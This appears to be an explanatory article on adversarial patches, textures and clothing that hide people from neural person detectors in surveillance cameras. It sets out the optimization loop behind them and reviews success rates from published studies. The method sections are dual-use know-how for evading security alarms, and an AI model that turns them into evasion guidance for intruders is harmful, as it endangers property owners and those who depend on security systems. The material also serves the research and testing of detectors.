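# Adversarial objects against people detection in video surveillance

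## How does a camera system decide that a person is present?

Video surveillance began as a way for guards to watch several places at once or review what had happened. Many systems now include a person detector, a neural network that draws boxes around people in an image and gives each box a score. The system can then raise an alarm, start a recording or count visitors when nobody is watching the screen.

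Changes to an image that are too small for the eye to notice can make a trained neural network of this kind give a wrong answer. Szegedy and co-workers reported this in 2014, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023). Two years later Kurakin and co-workers printed such images, photographed them with a phone and found that a network still mislabelled many of them. Researchers then moved on to things that a person can carry or wear. An adversarial object is a physical thing whose appearance somebody computed or chose to cause a detector error. An adversarial patch is an adversarial object in the form of a printed or displayed pattern covering a limited area, such as a board or the front of a shirt.

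404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (September 2026) describes a reporter standing before a camera whose software drew a green box labelled "PERSON" on a screen. When the reporter held up a shirt with blurry green and pink blotches, made by the artist Simon Weckert, the box vanished. It returned when the shirt came down. The camera kept filming throughout, but one step in a long chain of processing had failed. How much that matters in practice depends on the other steps. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) build their whole review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, around this point: a pattern that removes a person from one frame may achieve little if the system detects the person again a moment later.

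### From the lens to the detector

Light passes through the lens to a sensor, which collects it for a fraction of a second. A longer exposure makes the image brighter but blurs a walking person more. A processor in the camera then corrects colours, reduces noise and sharpens edges. Many cameras also merge a short and a long exposure to keep detail in both a sunlit driveway and a person in the shade. In the manual for its AXIS Object Analytics software, the Swedish camera maker Axis recommends turning on this function and lens distortion correction. The manual lists fog, direct light on the camera, poor lighting and image noise as reasons the software may detect a person late or never. Detectors miss people without any attack, so a test of an adversarial pattern means little unless somebody also films the same walk in ordinary clothes.

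The camera's encoder then compresses the image to save bandwidth and disk space, discarding fine detail and slight differences of colour. A detector inside the camera can work on the image before compression, while a detector on a separate recorder gets the compressed version.

Frigate, an open-source recording program that people run on their own computers, processes video in a typical order. According to its documentation page *Video pipeline*, the program usually takes a second, lower-resolution copy of the camera's feed and decodes it into full images. It may shrink these and keep only some of them, for instance five a second. It then compares successive images to find areas of movement and passes only those areas to the detector.

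Resizing limits how well any printed pattern can work at a distance. Axis says its software can detect a person as small as 4% of the image height in perfect conditions, but it recommends at least 8%. In a frame 1,080 pixels high, that is about 43 and 86 pixels. A chest print a quarter as tall as its wearer would span roughly 11 to 22 pixels. If the system shrinks the whole frame to a third of its height before detection, the print spans only about 4 to 7 pixels and keeps hardly any fine detail. The person shrinks too and becomes harder to detect. A system that crops the moving area instead of shrinking the frame preserves more detail in both the print and the person.

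An adversarial pattern does nothing against the motion step, since a walking person still changes the pixels. Older automatic alarms relied on motion alone, which caused false alarms. Axis' *Object detection explained* mentions passing shadows, headlights and gusts of wind. Manufacturers added person detectors largely to prevent these false alarms. As a result, the alarm now sounds only if the detector also recognizes the intruder as a person. If it doesn't, the system ignores the intruder's movement as it would a swaying branch.

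### What the detector computes

A one-stage detector computes boxes and labels in a single pass through the network. The best-known family is YOLO ("you only look once"), which is fast enough for live video. YOLO v3, released in 2018 and used in many experiments, divides the image into three grids, a coarse one for large objects and two finer ones for smaller objects. It predicts several boxes for each grid cell. For each box, the network outputs a position, a box confidence, and a probability for every class it can detect, such as person, car or dog. The box confidence, which many papers call "objectness", estimates whether the box contains any object. At an input size of 416 by 416 pixels, the network produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them useless.

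In Faster R-CNN, the standard two-stage detector, a small network first proposes regions that probably contain something. A second network then classifies each region and adjusts its outline. This takes longer than detecting objects in a single stage.

In either design, the system discards a box if its score is below a limit called the detection threshold. Suppose YOLO v3 gives a box around a man in a driveway a confidence of 0.92 and a person probability of 0.90. The score is usually the product of the two, 0.83, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system reports a person. If the man then wears a patterned shirt, the confidence might fall to 0.45 while the person probability barely changes, at about 0.91. The score is now 0.41 and the system discards the box, although anybody who plays the recording will see the man as clearly as before.

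The pattern in this example only halved the score, and a drop to 0.49 would also have been enough to remove the box. With a threshold of 0.4, the system would have kept the box, but it would probably also have raised more false alarms from shrubs and dogs.

According to Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) in *Seeing isn't Believing*, a detector misses an object when either the box confidence or the probability of the object's class drops below its threshold. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, targeted the box confidence (objectness score) with patterns on posters and clothes, designed to lower it in several common detectors. An attack can instead change the label, so that the system still detects an object but reports a dog or a chair. Against Faster R-CNN, a pattern can keep the person's region out of the proposals or disrupt the later classification. Some later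 YOLO versions, including YOLOv8, have no separate box confidence, so an attack can target only the class score.

Several neighbouring boxes usually fit the same person. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it strongly. For the maker of a pattern these duplicates are a nuisance, because one box above the threshold is enough for a detection. The pattern has to bring down every box that fits the wearer. (Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object and skip the step.)

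### From boxes to an alarm

A tracker links detections in successive frames into one moving person. Alert rules then apply to the track, and most of them use more than one frame. Frigate's *Filters* shows a configuration in which a single detection must score at least 0.5 to count, and the tracked object's median score must reach 0.7 before the program accepts it as a person. The Axis software requires an object to move within the scene for at least two seconds. Its user chooses whether an alarm is triggered when a person moves inside a marked area, crosses a line or stays too long. A person counts as crossing the line when their feet cross it.

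Axis also offers two rules, "motion in area" and "motion line crossing", that respond to any moving object without classifying it. Animals, flags and shadows cause false alarms, and the manual describes filters to reduce them. A shirt that defeats the person detector would not stop these rules from working, so a camera's vulnerability to the attack may depend on which rule it is set to use.

The system's settings also determine whether footage of the hidden person exists afterwards. A system that records around the clock keeps the footage until the storage period ends, but many owners save space by recording only when an event occurs. In the Axis manual's example, a detection starts a recording to the camera's memory card, which includes some seconds from before the event if the user has set a buffer. Without a detection, this rule saves nothing, so a pattern that hides a person from the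 detector could leave the owner with neither an alarm nor footage.

The last step may be a human viewer who receives an alert and looks at the picture, but this check can fail too. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (July 2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reproduces the account of a motorist whom police stopped after a plate reader matched "34 DTM" to a plate that read 34 10 DTM. Flock Safety, the company behind the reader, replied that it trains officers to compare the two. The officers would have noticed the mismatch if they had done so. There is no human check when the system misses a person, because no alert prompts anyone to look.

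### Where the steps run, and what newer products add

Exposure, image processing and compression take place in the camera, but the detector can run there or elsewhere. Axis runs its analysis on the camera, and so does the inexpensive Wyze Cam, according to the security company HiddenLayer. Frigate runs on a computer in the owner's building. Other products split the work between the camera and the cloud. Anava's *AXIS Object Analytics (AOAS)* describes a set-up in which the camera filters first and sends only relevant events to the cloud for analysis. This lowers costs, but if the small detector on the camera misses somebody, the larger model in the cloud never receives the image.

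The most important addition of 2025 and 2026 is search by description. Flock Safety, which supplies cameras to police departments across the United States, announced plain-language search in August 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). The company's page, *Flock FreeForm*, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a sample query and promises matches from video feeds, including those shared by other agencies. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* (July 2026) found that police had used the function to look for people at least hundreds of times, and that some searches covered many hundreds of cameras. WIRED reporters later reconstructed part of the interface from its code and found a watch list that monitors part of a city until somebody fitting a description appears, according to TechRadar's *Flock's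 AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. Such queries need full video cameras rather than plate readers. Flock also sells video cameras, and its Condor model can turn, zoom and follow a person who walks by, as Schneier relays in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*.

Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (2026) notes that Weckert's design makes the wearer stick out to the human eye, and such a garment is also easy to describe in a search box. The shirt could therefore make its wearer easier to find if the search examines whole frames. If the search examines only the image areas that a person detector has already boxed, a wearer the detector missed might never enter the index.

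### Attacks, access and measures

A hiding attack, such as the shirt, makes the detector miss something that is there, while an appearing attack, such as a poster that the system labels as a person, makes it report something that is not there. A man whom the detector labels as a dog is also hidden from an alarm that responds only to people.

How much the attacker knows about the detector makes a large difference. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its structure and learned parameters, and can calculate how each change of colour would affect the score. With grey-box access, the attacker knows part of the system, for example that a product uses some version of YOLO, but not its parameters or threshold. With black-box access, the attacker has only the outputs, or nothing. Zhao and colleagues computed their patterns with white-box access and then tried them on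 other detectors as a preliminary black-box test. Success against a detector other than the one used to compute the pattern is called transfer. An attacker facing a real building normally has only grey-box or black-box access. Weckert says openly that his demonstrations use a generic open-source YOLO detector, and he makes no claim about any government system because outsiders cannot test those.

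Researchers test the pattern digitally, by pasting it into image files, and physically, by making the object and filming it. Physical tests are harder to pass. Nguyen and colleagues point out that printing loses fine detail, that bodies bend while traffic signs stay flat, and that a site may have several cameras with different lenses and settings.

For video the usual measure is the frame success rate. Zhao and colleagues define it as

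f = N_fooled / N_all × 100,

the number of frames in which the attack fools the detector, divided by the number of all frames in the video. If a man crosses a yard in ten seconds, the system analyses five frames a second and the detector misses him in 40 of the 50 frames, the rate is 80%. The ten remaining frames may lie scattered over the walk or form one unbroken stretch of two seconds at the door, and the rate is the same.

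The figure also needs a baseline. When Zhao and colleagues hid a stop sign from YOLO v3, their average success rate was 89% at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. They attribute the difference to the detector, which detects closer objects better. Part of a high rate at long range may therefore come from the detector's weakness. They also filmed the unaltered sign and showed that the higher rates at wide angles came mostly from the pattern.

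Average precision (AP) measures a detector's performance on a whole set of test images. The tester sorts all boxes by score and lowers the threshold step by step. At each step, precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people in the images found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 100%. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues cited YOLO's AP of 56.0% on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, as an example of superior accuracy. Newer models have scored higher, and the figure covers many kinds of object besides people.

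Papers on attacks often report how far a pattern lowers the AP for people. This number can mislead, because AP depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a pattern lowers every person's score from 0.83 to 0.41 and nothing else in the images scores above 0.41. AP doesn't change, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 reports nobody. An owner also can't tell from a large fall in AP how many people the system would miss at its threshold.

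### Who would want this, and for what

An intruder must avoid triggering an alarm the whole time he is in view of any camera along his route, including cameras that respond to motion alone. He usually does not know which detection model is in use and cannot test against it without risking an alarm. Being recorded may matter less to him, provided that nobody looks at the footage in time and nobody can recognise him later. Someone who wants to wear out the guards instead needs false detections. Dela Cruz and colleagues list flooding a system with these to distract its operators as one aim.

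Other wearers object to mass surveillance. Rachele Didero, founder of the clothing brand Cap_able, complains in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* (July 2026) that people can refuse cookies on a website but cannot opt out of cameras in the street. Distrust of the operators adds to this objection. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of cities and agencies had ended their relations with Flock after officers had used the system for personal searches, and amid fears about immigration enforcement. For these wearers, a garment that hides them from only some cameras still has some value. But it would have to work all day against many unknown models, and hiding the body from a person detector does not guarantee protection from face recognition, which is separate software.

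Testers at a manufacturer, a customer or a university have the easiest task. They may have white-box access, they can film the same walk fifty times, and a single reproducible failure is a useful result.

An adversarial patch tries to remove only the box that a detector draws around a person, leaving the camera untouched and the face in plain view. Older methods interfere with the camera or hide the face. Covering the lens removes the picture for everyone, and the owner can see that it has gone. In *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, Anderson (2026) meets a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who blocks a roadside camera with a sign taped to a roof rake as an open protest. *NaturalAE* (2020) notes that even a small computed sticker on the lens is easy for people to spot. Someone also has to reach the camera to attach it. A mask hides a person's identity, but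 the wearer still has a visible head, trunk and legs, so a person detector will normally put a box around them.

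## How can a printed pattern hide a person from a detector?

A printed board held in front of the chest can hide a person from a detector even though the head, arms and legs remain visible. The detector computes the score of a box from the pixels inside and around it, so the board's pixels affect the score. A program designs the pattern by starting from random colours and changing them in small steps, over hundreds of passes through a set of photographs, until the detector's scores for the people in them stop falling.

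*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) described the first printable pattern for hiding a person from a detector. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape, mostly the same colour, and the same spot for a sticker. People vary in clothes, build, skin colour and pose, and may face away from the camera, so a pattern computed from a single photograph would probably fail on another person.

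### How the program finds the pattern

The three researchers, at KU Leuven in Belgium, used a loop that most later work has kept:

1. Run the detector over a collection of photographs and note where it draws boxes around people.
2. Paste the current pattern onto each person, at a fixed position relative to the box, after changing its size, angle and brightness at random.
3. Run the detector over the altered photographs and read the scores it still gives the people.
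4. Calculate, for every pixel of the pattern, whether a little more or less of each colour would lower the scores.
5. Change all the pixels slightly in that direction and go back to step 2 with other photographs.

Step 4 needs white-box access. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, so calculus gives the effect of each input pixel on the final score. Developers use the same calculation, called backpropagation, to adjust a network's parameters during training. Here the parameters stay fixed and only the pattern changes. The calculation must also include the pasting, tilting and scaling, so researchers write those steps as formulas they can differentiate.

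In the notation of Wu and colleagues, with two extra terms that the Leuven group used, the program looks for the pattern P with the lowest value of

E[ S(R(I, P, θ)) ] + α · NPS(P) + β · TV(P).

I is a photograph, and θ is a random choice of size, angle, lighting and similar settings. R(I, P, θ) is the photograph with the pattern P pasted in using those settings, and S is the detector's score for the people in it. E is the expectation, or average, over all photographs and random choices. The program cannot compute this average exactly, so it estimates it in each round from a small random batch. NPS and TV describe the pattern itself and don't involve the detector.

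Averaging over random changes is called expectation over transformation. Athalye and co-workers introduced it for 3D-printed objects that had to fool a network from many sides. Suppose one pattern lowers a man's score to 0.10 when he holds it upright but only to 0.80 when he tilts it by ten degrees, while another lowers it to 0.40 in both positions. A program that pasted in only upright copies would select the first pattern. A program that averages over both positions gets 0.45 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so it selects the second, which stays below a detection threshold of 0.5 either way. Thys and colleagues rotated their pattern by up to 20 degrees each way, scaled it, added noise and varied its brightness and contrast.

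The benefit of randomly changing the pattern while computing it depends on how the effect is measured. Wu and colleagues computed one pattern with the usual random changes and another with only random resizing, then printed both as posters. The first poster lowered the detector's average precision (AP) further, but its advantage shrank when they counted how often each poster hid its holder.

NPS, the non-printability score, takes the difference between each pixel and the nearest colour on a list of printable ones, and adds these differences up:

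NPS(P) = Σ over pixels p of min over printable colours c of |p − c|.

A screen can show some bright colours that ink cannot reproduce. Without this term the program might rely on them, and the printer would then replace them with something else. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √( (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ).

The smoothness term is small for broad patches of colour and large for speckle, which a camera would blur away at any distance. Wu and colleagues give another reason for using the term. When the program shrinks a detailed pattern to fit a small person, it skips some pixels nearly every time. Without the smoothness term, these pixels would keep their random starting colours, but the term pulls them towards the colours of their neighbours. Researchers set the weights α and β by trial and error.

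### Which score to lower

The Leuven group attacked YOLOv2 with separate patterns designed to lower the objectness (the box confidence), the person probability, and the product of the two. Lowering the person probability tended to push the box into another class, and one pattern designed to lower the product came to look like a teddy bear to people as well as to the detector. The researchers considered such a pattern less useful against other detectors, which may not have been trained with a teddy bear class. Lowering objectness did not have this side effect and gave the best results.

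One surviving box is enough for a detection, and hundreds or thousands of candidates usually overlap the same person. Thys and colleagues lowered the highest score in the image, whichever box had it at that moment. Wu and colleagues instead added up a penalty over all candidates:

Σ over boxes i of max(s_i + 1, 0)².

Their scores s_i are raw outputs, where a positive number means the box contains a person. A box at +2 adds 9 to the sum, a box at 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The program therefore works on boxes that could still cause a detection and ignores those already far below the threshold.

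### The cardboard patch of 2019

For their main test, Thys and colleagues pasted the finished patterns into test photographs from INRIA, a collection of mostly full-length pedestrians. They counted the boxes that YOLOv2 drew on the unaltered photographs as correct, so recall without a patch was 100% by definition. At a detection threshold of 0.4, the objectness pattern lowered recall to 26.46%, meaning the detector missed nearly three quarters of the people it had found before. Recall fell to 39.31% with the pattern based on the product of objectness and person probability, and to 77.58% with the one based on person probability alone. A patch of random noise in the same place lowered recall only to 87.14%.

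They published AP as a curve without exact values. Hu, Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) and found that AP fell from 1.000 to 0.352. A new pattern they computed with the published code gave 0.378, so the result did not depend on one unusually effective pattern.

All these figures come from digital tests. For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on a board of about 40 by 40 centimetres and filmed people holding it. The video shows the box disappearing, and they judged that the board worked "quite well", but they did not count the frames in which it did. They also noticed that the holder had to keep the board in the right place. The program had always pasted the pattern at the centre of the person, and the patch also tended to fail in the test photographs when it was off-centre.

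Any board hides part of the body, so some of the effect could come from covering the chest. Wu and colleagues tested this by digitally adding patches to COCO photographs. YOLOv2's average precision for people was 63.6% without a patch and 48.0% with a plain grey one. It fell to 43.4% with a detail from a Georges Seurat painting that resembles their best pattern, and to 10.7% with the pattern itself. A printed poster of the pattern hid people poorly when held upside down. The detector therefore reacts to a particular arrangement of shapes, and covering the body explains only the smaller part of the loss.

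### From cardboard to cloth

Unlike a flat board, a shirt wrinkles with every step. Each fold moves some parts of the print closer together and hides others, and random rotations and scalings don't imitate this. In 2020 Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added a model of folds to the optimization loop. To measure how a shirt deforms, they first printed a checkerboard on one and filmed people walking in it. They recorded 40 videos of five to ten seconds, 2,003 frames in all, in one outdoor and three indoor scenes.

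Software can find the corners of a checkerboard in a photograph. For a pair of frames, the researchers aligned the two views, matched each corner to the nearest one in the other frame and so learned how far each corner had moved. They filled in the cloth between the corners with a thin plate spline, a formula for bending a flat sheet smoothly through given points. It gives the sideways shift of a point p with coordinates x and y as

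Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ c_i · U(distance from p to corner i), with U(r) = r² log r.

The terms with a₀, a₁ and a₂ move, stretch or slant the print as a whole, and the sum adds local bulges around the corners. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. Before pasting in each candidate pattern, the program could now bend it the way real cloth had bent. The team also replaced the non-printability score with a formula that predicts how each colour on the screen will look after printing and filming.

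In the digital test, Xu and colleagues pasted the pattern into ten more videos from the same scenes. A frame counted as a success only if YOLOv2 missed the wearer and still detected a person in ordinary clothes. The pattern succeeded in 74% of frames, compared with 48% for a version computed without the fold model and 24% for a pattern made with the Leuven code. The figures for Faster R-CNN were 61%, 34% and 22%.

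They then printed the shirts and used a phone to film 24 videos of two or three people walking together, one of them wearing the pattern. The new shirt succeeded in 57% of frames against YOLOv2, compared with 37% without the fold model and 18% for the Leuven pattern. It succeeded in 47% of frames against Faster R-CNN. It worked better indoors than outdoors, and it also worked for people and places not in the checkerboard recordings.

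These tests used a detection threshold of 0.7, so a box with a score of 0.65 counted as a miss, though many systems would have reported it. A lower threshold would have given a lower success rate. Success also varied with posture. With the camera one to two metres away, the shirt succeeded in 63% of frames while its wearer ran on the spot, 53% while he crouched and 32% while he sat. It worked when the wearer turned up to about 20 degrees away from the camera but lost much of its effect at 30 degrees, because part of the print went out of view.

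### Why printed patterns do worse than pasted ones

Wu and colleagues photographed a person in eight patterned garments at ten places, from the front and the back and at two distances, and took control pictures in ordinary clothes. The best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs, close to Xu and colleagues' result. Larger prints worked better than smaller ones. When the detector did find the wearer, it often drew several boxes around parts of the body instead of one around the whole body.

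To find out what caused the rest of the gap between digital and printed patterns, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by printing 20 photographs of people, laying small printed patterns on them and photographing the result. The people, poses and background were the same as in the image files, which removed most of the differences between a pasted pattern and a worn one. If the fabric or the large printing format had caused the loss, the patterns on the dolls should have worked nearly as well as the digital ones. They worked only slightly better than the life-size posters. The team concluded that most of the loss arises in the camera, through its image processing, compression and coarse grid of pixels. They inferred this by elimination from a small set of pictures, but it is consistent with how surveillance systems handle images, which involves all the same steps.

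Xu and colleagues found that modeling the folds in cloth with thin plate splines helped, but Wu and colleagues found that it hurt. The pattern Wu and colleagues made this way did worse than their standard one, both in image files and on cloth. They think the extra distortion made it harder for the program to find a good pattern. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues took their distortions from a real shirt in motion, while Wu and colleagues bent the pattern at random. Later work with simulated cloth supports Xu and colleagues' finding.

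### Patterns that cover the whole garment

A single print on the chest becomes less effective when the wearer turns, even if its design accounts for folds in the fabric. The camera then captures only a strip of the print, which the program did not optimize to work alone. Covering the garment with copies of the same patch does not fully solve the problem, because the camera then captures pieces of several copies. In the digital test by Hu and colleagues, the whole Leuven patch lowered AP to 0.352, but pieces cut at random from a tiled version lowered it only to 0.827.

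They designed a texture so that any piece of it would work. They trained a small generator network that turns random numbers into a pattern, applying the same calculation at every position so that the pattern can be any size and keep the same character throughout. During training, the program cut out pieces, pasted them onto images of people and adjusted the generator until a typical piece lowered the detector's scores. It then searched for the block of input numbers that gave the most effective texture when repeated side by side. To avoid weak seams, it treated opposite edges of the block as joined and tested pieces that ran across the joins. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered AP to 0.362, almost as far as the whole Leuven patch did.

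A tailor sewed the printed polyester into T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people wearing them turned slowly two metres from a camera, in a laboratory and on a brick path, and the team took 192 frames for each garment. They averaged the success rate over nine detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 so that the result would depend less on any one threshold. The success rate against YOLOv2 was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, compared with 9% for clothing in random colours. It was close to 100% from the front and back, and lowest from the side, where the camera captures the least cloth.

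Patterns computed for other detectors reached 93% against Faster R-CNN and 70% against YOLOv3, though for YOLOv3 Hu and colleagues first shrank the images to half their size. Over the full turn, the older prints by Thys and Xu left AP at 0.995 and 1.000 respectively, so they had almost no effect on detection. The comparison puts the older designs at a disadvantage, because Hu and colleagues copied them from the illustrations in the papers and tested them from angles they weren't designed for.

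### Garments designed on a digital body

A repeating texture uses the same motif on the sleeve, the back and the trouser leg. Designers can do better if the program models where each piece of cloth will sit. In 2022 Hu and colleagues rejected this approach because computer graphics imitated moving clothes poorly. A year later some of the same researchers used it to make a garment that resembles ordinary camouflage. The program wraps a flat map of the shirt and trousers around a digital body, renders the body from a random angle in front of a random background, runs the detector and calculates how the colours on the map affect the score. The rest of the loop is unchanged.

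Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, 2025) used this method without the camouflage requirement, so the program could set every pixel freely. During the computation, they also shifted the map at random by up to a tenth of its size to allow for small tailoring errors and differences between the wearer's body and the digital model. Two people, 178 to 188 centimetres tall, wore the clothes and turned in circles four metres from the camera. At a detection threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN without any defence missed them in 96.09% of the frames. The clothes did not disguise them from human observers, because Zhang and colleagues had not tried to make the pattern look natural.

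A high average over frames can come with a few frames in which the detector finds the wearer easily. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, therefore computed a shirt, trousers and a hat on whole walking sequences, with simulated cloth that swings and creases as the digital figure moves. They gave each frame t with score s_t the weight

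w_t = exp(2·s_t) / Σ_k exp(2·s_k).

A frame with a score of 0.9 therefore counts about five times as much as one with 0.1, so the program gives the most weight to frames in which the wearer is most visible to the detector. The researchers limited each garment to six colours that the printer could reproduce. The patterns began as product photographs of Southeast Asian-style clothes and still partly resembled them.

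Zhou and colleagues filmed the outfit indoors and outdoors with a camera 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground, which is closer to a real installation than the eye-level cameras used in earlier tests. The wearer started three metres away, and each clip lasted about three seconds. They counted a frame as a success if YOLOv3 gave no score of 0.3 or more, or if its box barely overlapped the person. The frame success rate was 86.2%, but the wearer stayed undetected throughout only 19 of 48 clips (39.6%). In the digital test, which used rendered clothes, the figures were 94.7% and 73.6%, so switching to real clothes lowered whole-clip success much more than frame success.

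They also filmed reduced versions. Without the hat, the frame success rate dropped to 61.7%, probably because the head is a strong cue for the detector. An outfit computed frame by frame evaded the detector in 71.3% of frames, but throughout only two of 48 clips. Without the cloth simulation, the outfit evaded it in 56.6% of frames and throughout one clip. The paper does not give the number of wearers, so the results may depend on one person's build and gait.

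*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small square tiles. A program adjusts the coloured shapes on each of 76 tiles while choosing which tile goes where, and makes neighbouring tiles meet without a visible edge. It renders the clothed figure in front of street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and night. In digital tests, the pattern hid the figure from YOLOv5 in 97.5% of images, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage.

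In the same paper, Wang and colleagues repeated older patterns over the entire shirt and trousers. This raised the Leuven patch's result from 12.6% to 62.1% and the 2022 texture's from 39.1% to 96.9%, almost the same as the new design's. Against this detector, most of the gain came from covering more of the body, and the main advantage of the tiles is that they pass for ordinary camouflage.

The percentages in these papers can't be used to rank the patterns, because each team chose its own detector, camera position and threshold. The 2023 camouflage garment reached 73.6% in Wang and colleagues' digital test and 40.8% in Zhou and colleagues' test, which used raised cameras and YOLOv3. Wang and colleagues also filmed their own clothing design and report success above 90% at most angles of a full turn, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. They do not state in the main text how many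 people wore the clothing, how far the wearers stood from the camera or which detector analysed the film.

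## Does the pattern keep working from sunshine to shadow and from driveway to grass?

A person walking past a surveillance camera may move from sun to shade, step off the driveway onto the lawn, come closer and turn, all within a few seconds. Zhao and colleagues therefore required that a moving pattern stay effective as the light and ground change, and that it fool the camera's detector in "most, if not all, of the frames". They judged that published attacks were still far from this. The two stop-sign attacks they compared with their own had reached 12 metres at most, and nobody had shown that either worked at wide angles.

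Researchers have since tested most of these changes one at a time, first on road signs and later on people. Patterns still worked under each change in some tests, but their effectiveness often dropped sharply and unpredictably.

### What a few steps do to the pixels

A camera usually sets one exposure for the whole picture. If that exposure suits a sunlit driveway, a wearer who steps into the shade looks darker in the image, and the dark colours of the print move closer to black. In full sun, the pale colours can reach the highest value the sensor records, so different tones become the same white. Glare from glossy ink or fabric also adds white light over the print. All of these effects reduce the contrast between neighbouring shapes, and the pattern needs that contrast to disturb the detector.

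The colour of the light changes too. Shade under a clear sky is bluer than direct sunlight, and a lawn reflects some green onto whoever stands on it. The camera's automatic colour correction adjusts the picture as a whole, so it may not restore the shirt's colours.

The programs that compute patterns vary brightness and contrast at random to account for some changes in lighting. These variations usually apply equally to the whole print, so they don't imitate a shadow edge across the chest that leaves one half much brighter than the other.

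The colours of a pattern blend together when the wearer is far from the camera. Suppose the picture covers nine metres vertically at the wearer's distance. With 1,080 pixel rows, each row covers about 0.8 centimetres. If the system shrinks the picture to a fifth of its height before detection, each row covers about four centimetres, and red and green stripes two centimetres wide merge into one brownish tone. The wearer is still at least 40 rows tall, which may be enough for the system to detect them.

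When the wearer turns, the print looks narrower to the camera. A flat print turned by an angle φ away from the camera keeps cos φ of its apparent width, which is 87% at 30 degrees, 71% at 45 and 50% at 60. A high camera reduces the print's apparent height in the same way. If the camera is five metres up a pole and the wearer stands five metres from the base, the line from lens to chest slopes down at about 37 degrees, and 80% of the print's height remains. At two metres from the base, the slope is about 62 degrees and less than half remains.

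The ground and surroundings can affect whether the pattern works, even when the print itself looks exactly the same. A detector computes each box from a wide area of the image, and it learned its classes from photographs that show objects in their usual places. Zhao and colleagues found that a familiar setting makes an object harder to hide. A stop sign on a pole beside a road resembles the detector's training photographs, which partly offsets the pattern's effect.

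### Two remedies, tested on a stop sign

Zhao and colleagues made two changes to the loop that computes a hiding pattern. The first involves the detector's hidden layers, the steps between the image and the final scores. Each hidden layer produces features, numbers that measure how strongly certain shapes, colours or combinations of them appear in each part of the image. Most programs adjust the pattern only to lower the final scores. Zhao and colleagues' program also adjusts it to disturb the features, so that less information about the sign reaches the last layer.

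In every round, it runs the detector on two images that are identical except that one sign carries the pattern. It picks out the features that belong to the area of the sign and averages them. A layer with 256 filters, for example, yields 256 averages per image. If v is the list of averages for the plain sign and v′ the list for the altered one, the disturbance is

D = Σ |v − v′|².

The program then looks for the pattern with the lowest value of

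C + p + 0.1 / D,

where C is the box confidence and p the probability of the class "stop sign". Since D is in the denominator, a larger disturbance lowers the total. The term is steep when D is small and nearly flat when D is large, so it mainly penalises patterns that leave the features almost untouched. To save computation, the researchers used only a few hidden layers of YOLOv3, one for each size of feature map.

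The second change replaces random backgrounds with plausible ones. The program searches the web for "stop sign" and uses a detector to find the sign in each photograph. It estimates the sign's angle from the proportions of the detector's box, then replaces the sign with the patterned one at the same size and angle. It also searches for related words such as "road", finds the road in those photographs, and places the patterned sign beside it. A pattern that works only against an odd background, such as a sofa, no longer gets a good result during the computation, so the program has to keep improving it.

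The team measured the benefit with the camera straight in front of the sign, at distances from 5 to 25 metres. Plausible backgrounds raised success from 31% to 53% of frames against YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN. Disturbing the hidden layers raised the YOLOv3 figure further, to 60%. Most of the gain therefore came from better background photographs, which are easy for an attacker to get.

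### How the sign fared indoors and outdoors

The background and the pole made a large difference to how often the pattern hid the sign when the researchers filmed it from 25 metres down to one metre. They also pasted the sign into 10,000 test images for comparison. The table gives the share of frames or images in which the pattern hid the sign.

| Detector and object | Filmed indoors | Filmed outdoors | Image files, indoor background | Image files, outdoor background |
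|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, sign on its pole | 92.4% | 53% | 89% | 73% |
| YOLOv3, sign without pole | 100% | 76.6% | 97% | 87% |
| Faster R-CNN, sign on its pole | 75.1% | 67% | 93% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN, sign without pole | 91.1% | 81% | 99% | 94% |

Moving the sign on its pole outdoors reduced the pattern's effectiveness against YOLOv3 by 39 percentage points. The background is probably not the only reason, because the drop in the image files was only 16 points. Against Faster R-CNN, though, the drop was smaller on film (8 points) than in the image files (19 points). Filming outdoors changes both the light and the background, and these tests can't separate their effects.

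The pole made the sign harder to hide in every comparison. A person's head and legs may also make the person harder to hide, since a printed shirt doesn't cover them. Consistent with this, the outfit tested by Zhou and colleagues became much less effective without its hat.

The pattern did better from the side than from the front. Averaged over 5 to 25 metres, it succeeded in 83% of frames at 60 degrees and in 60% straight ahead. Without the pattern, YOLOv3 missed the sign in about 9% of frames at 60 degrees and about 2% straight ahead.

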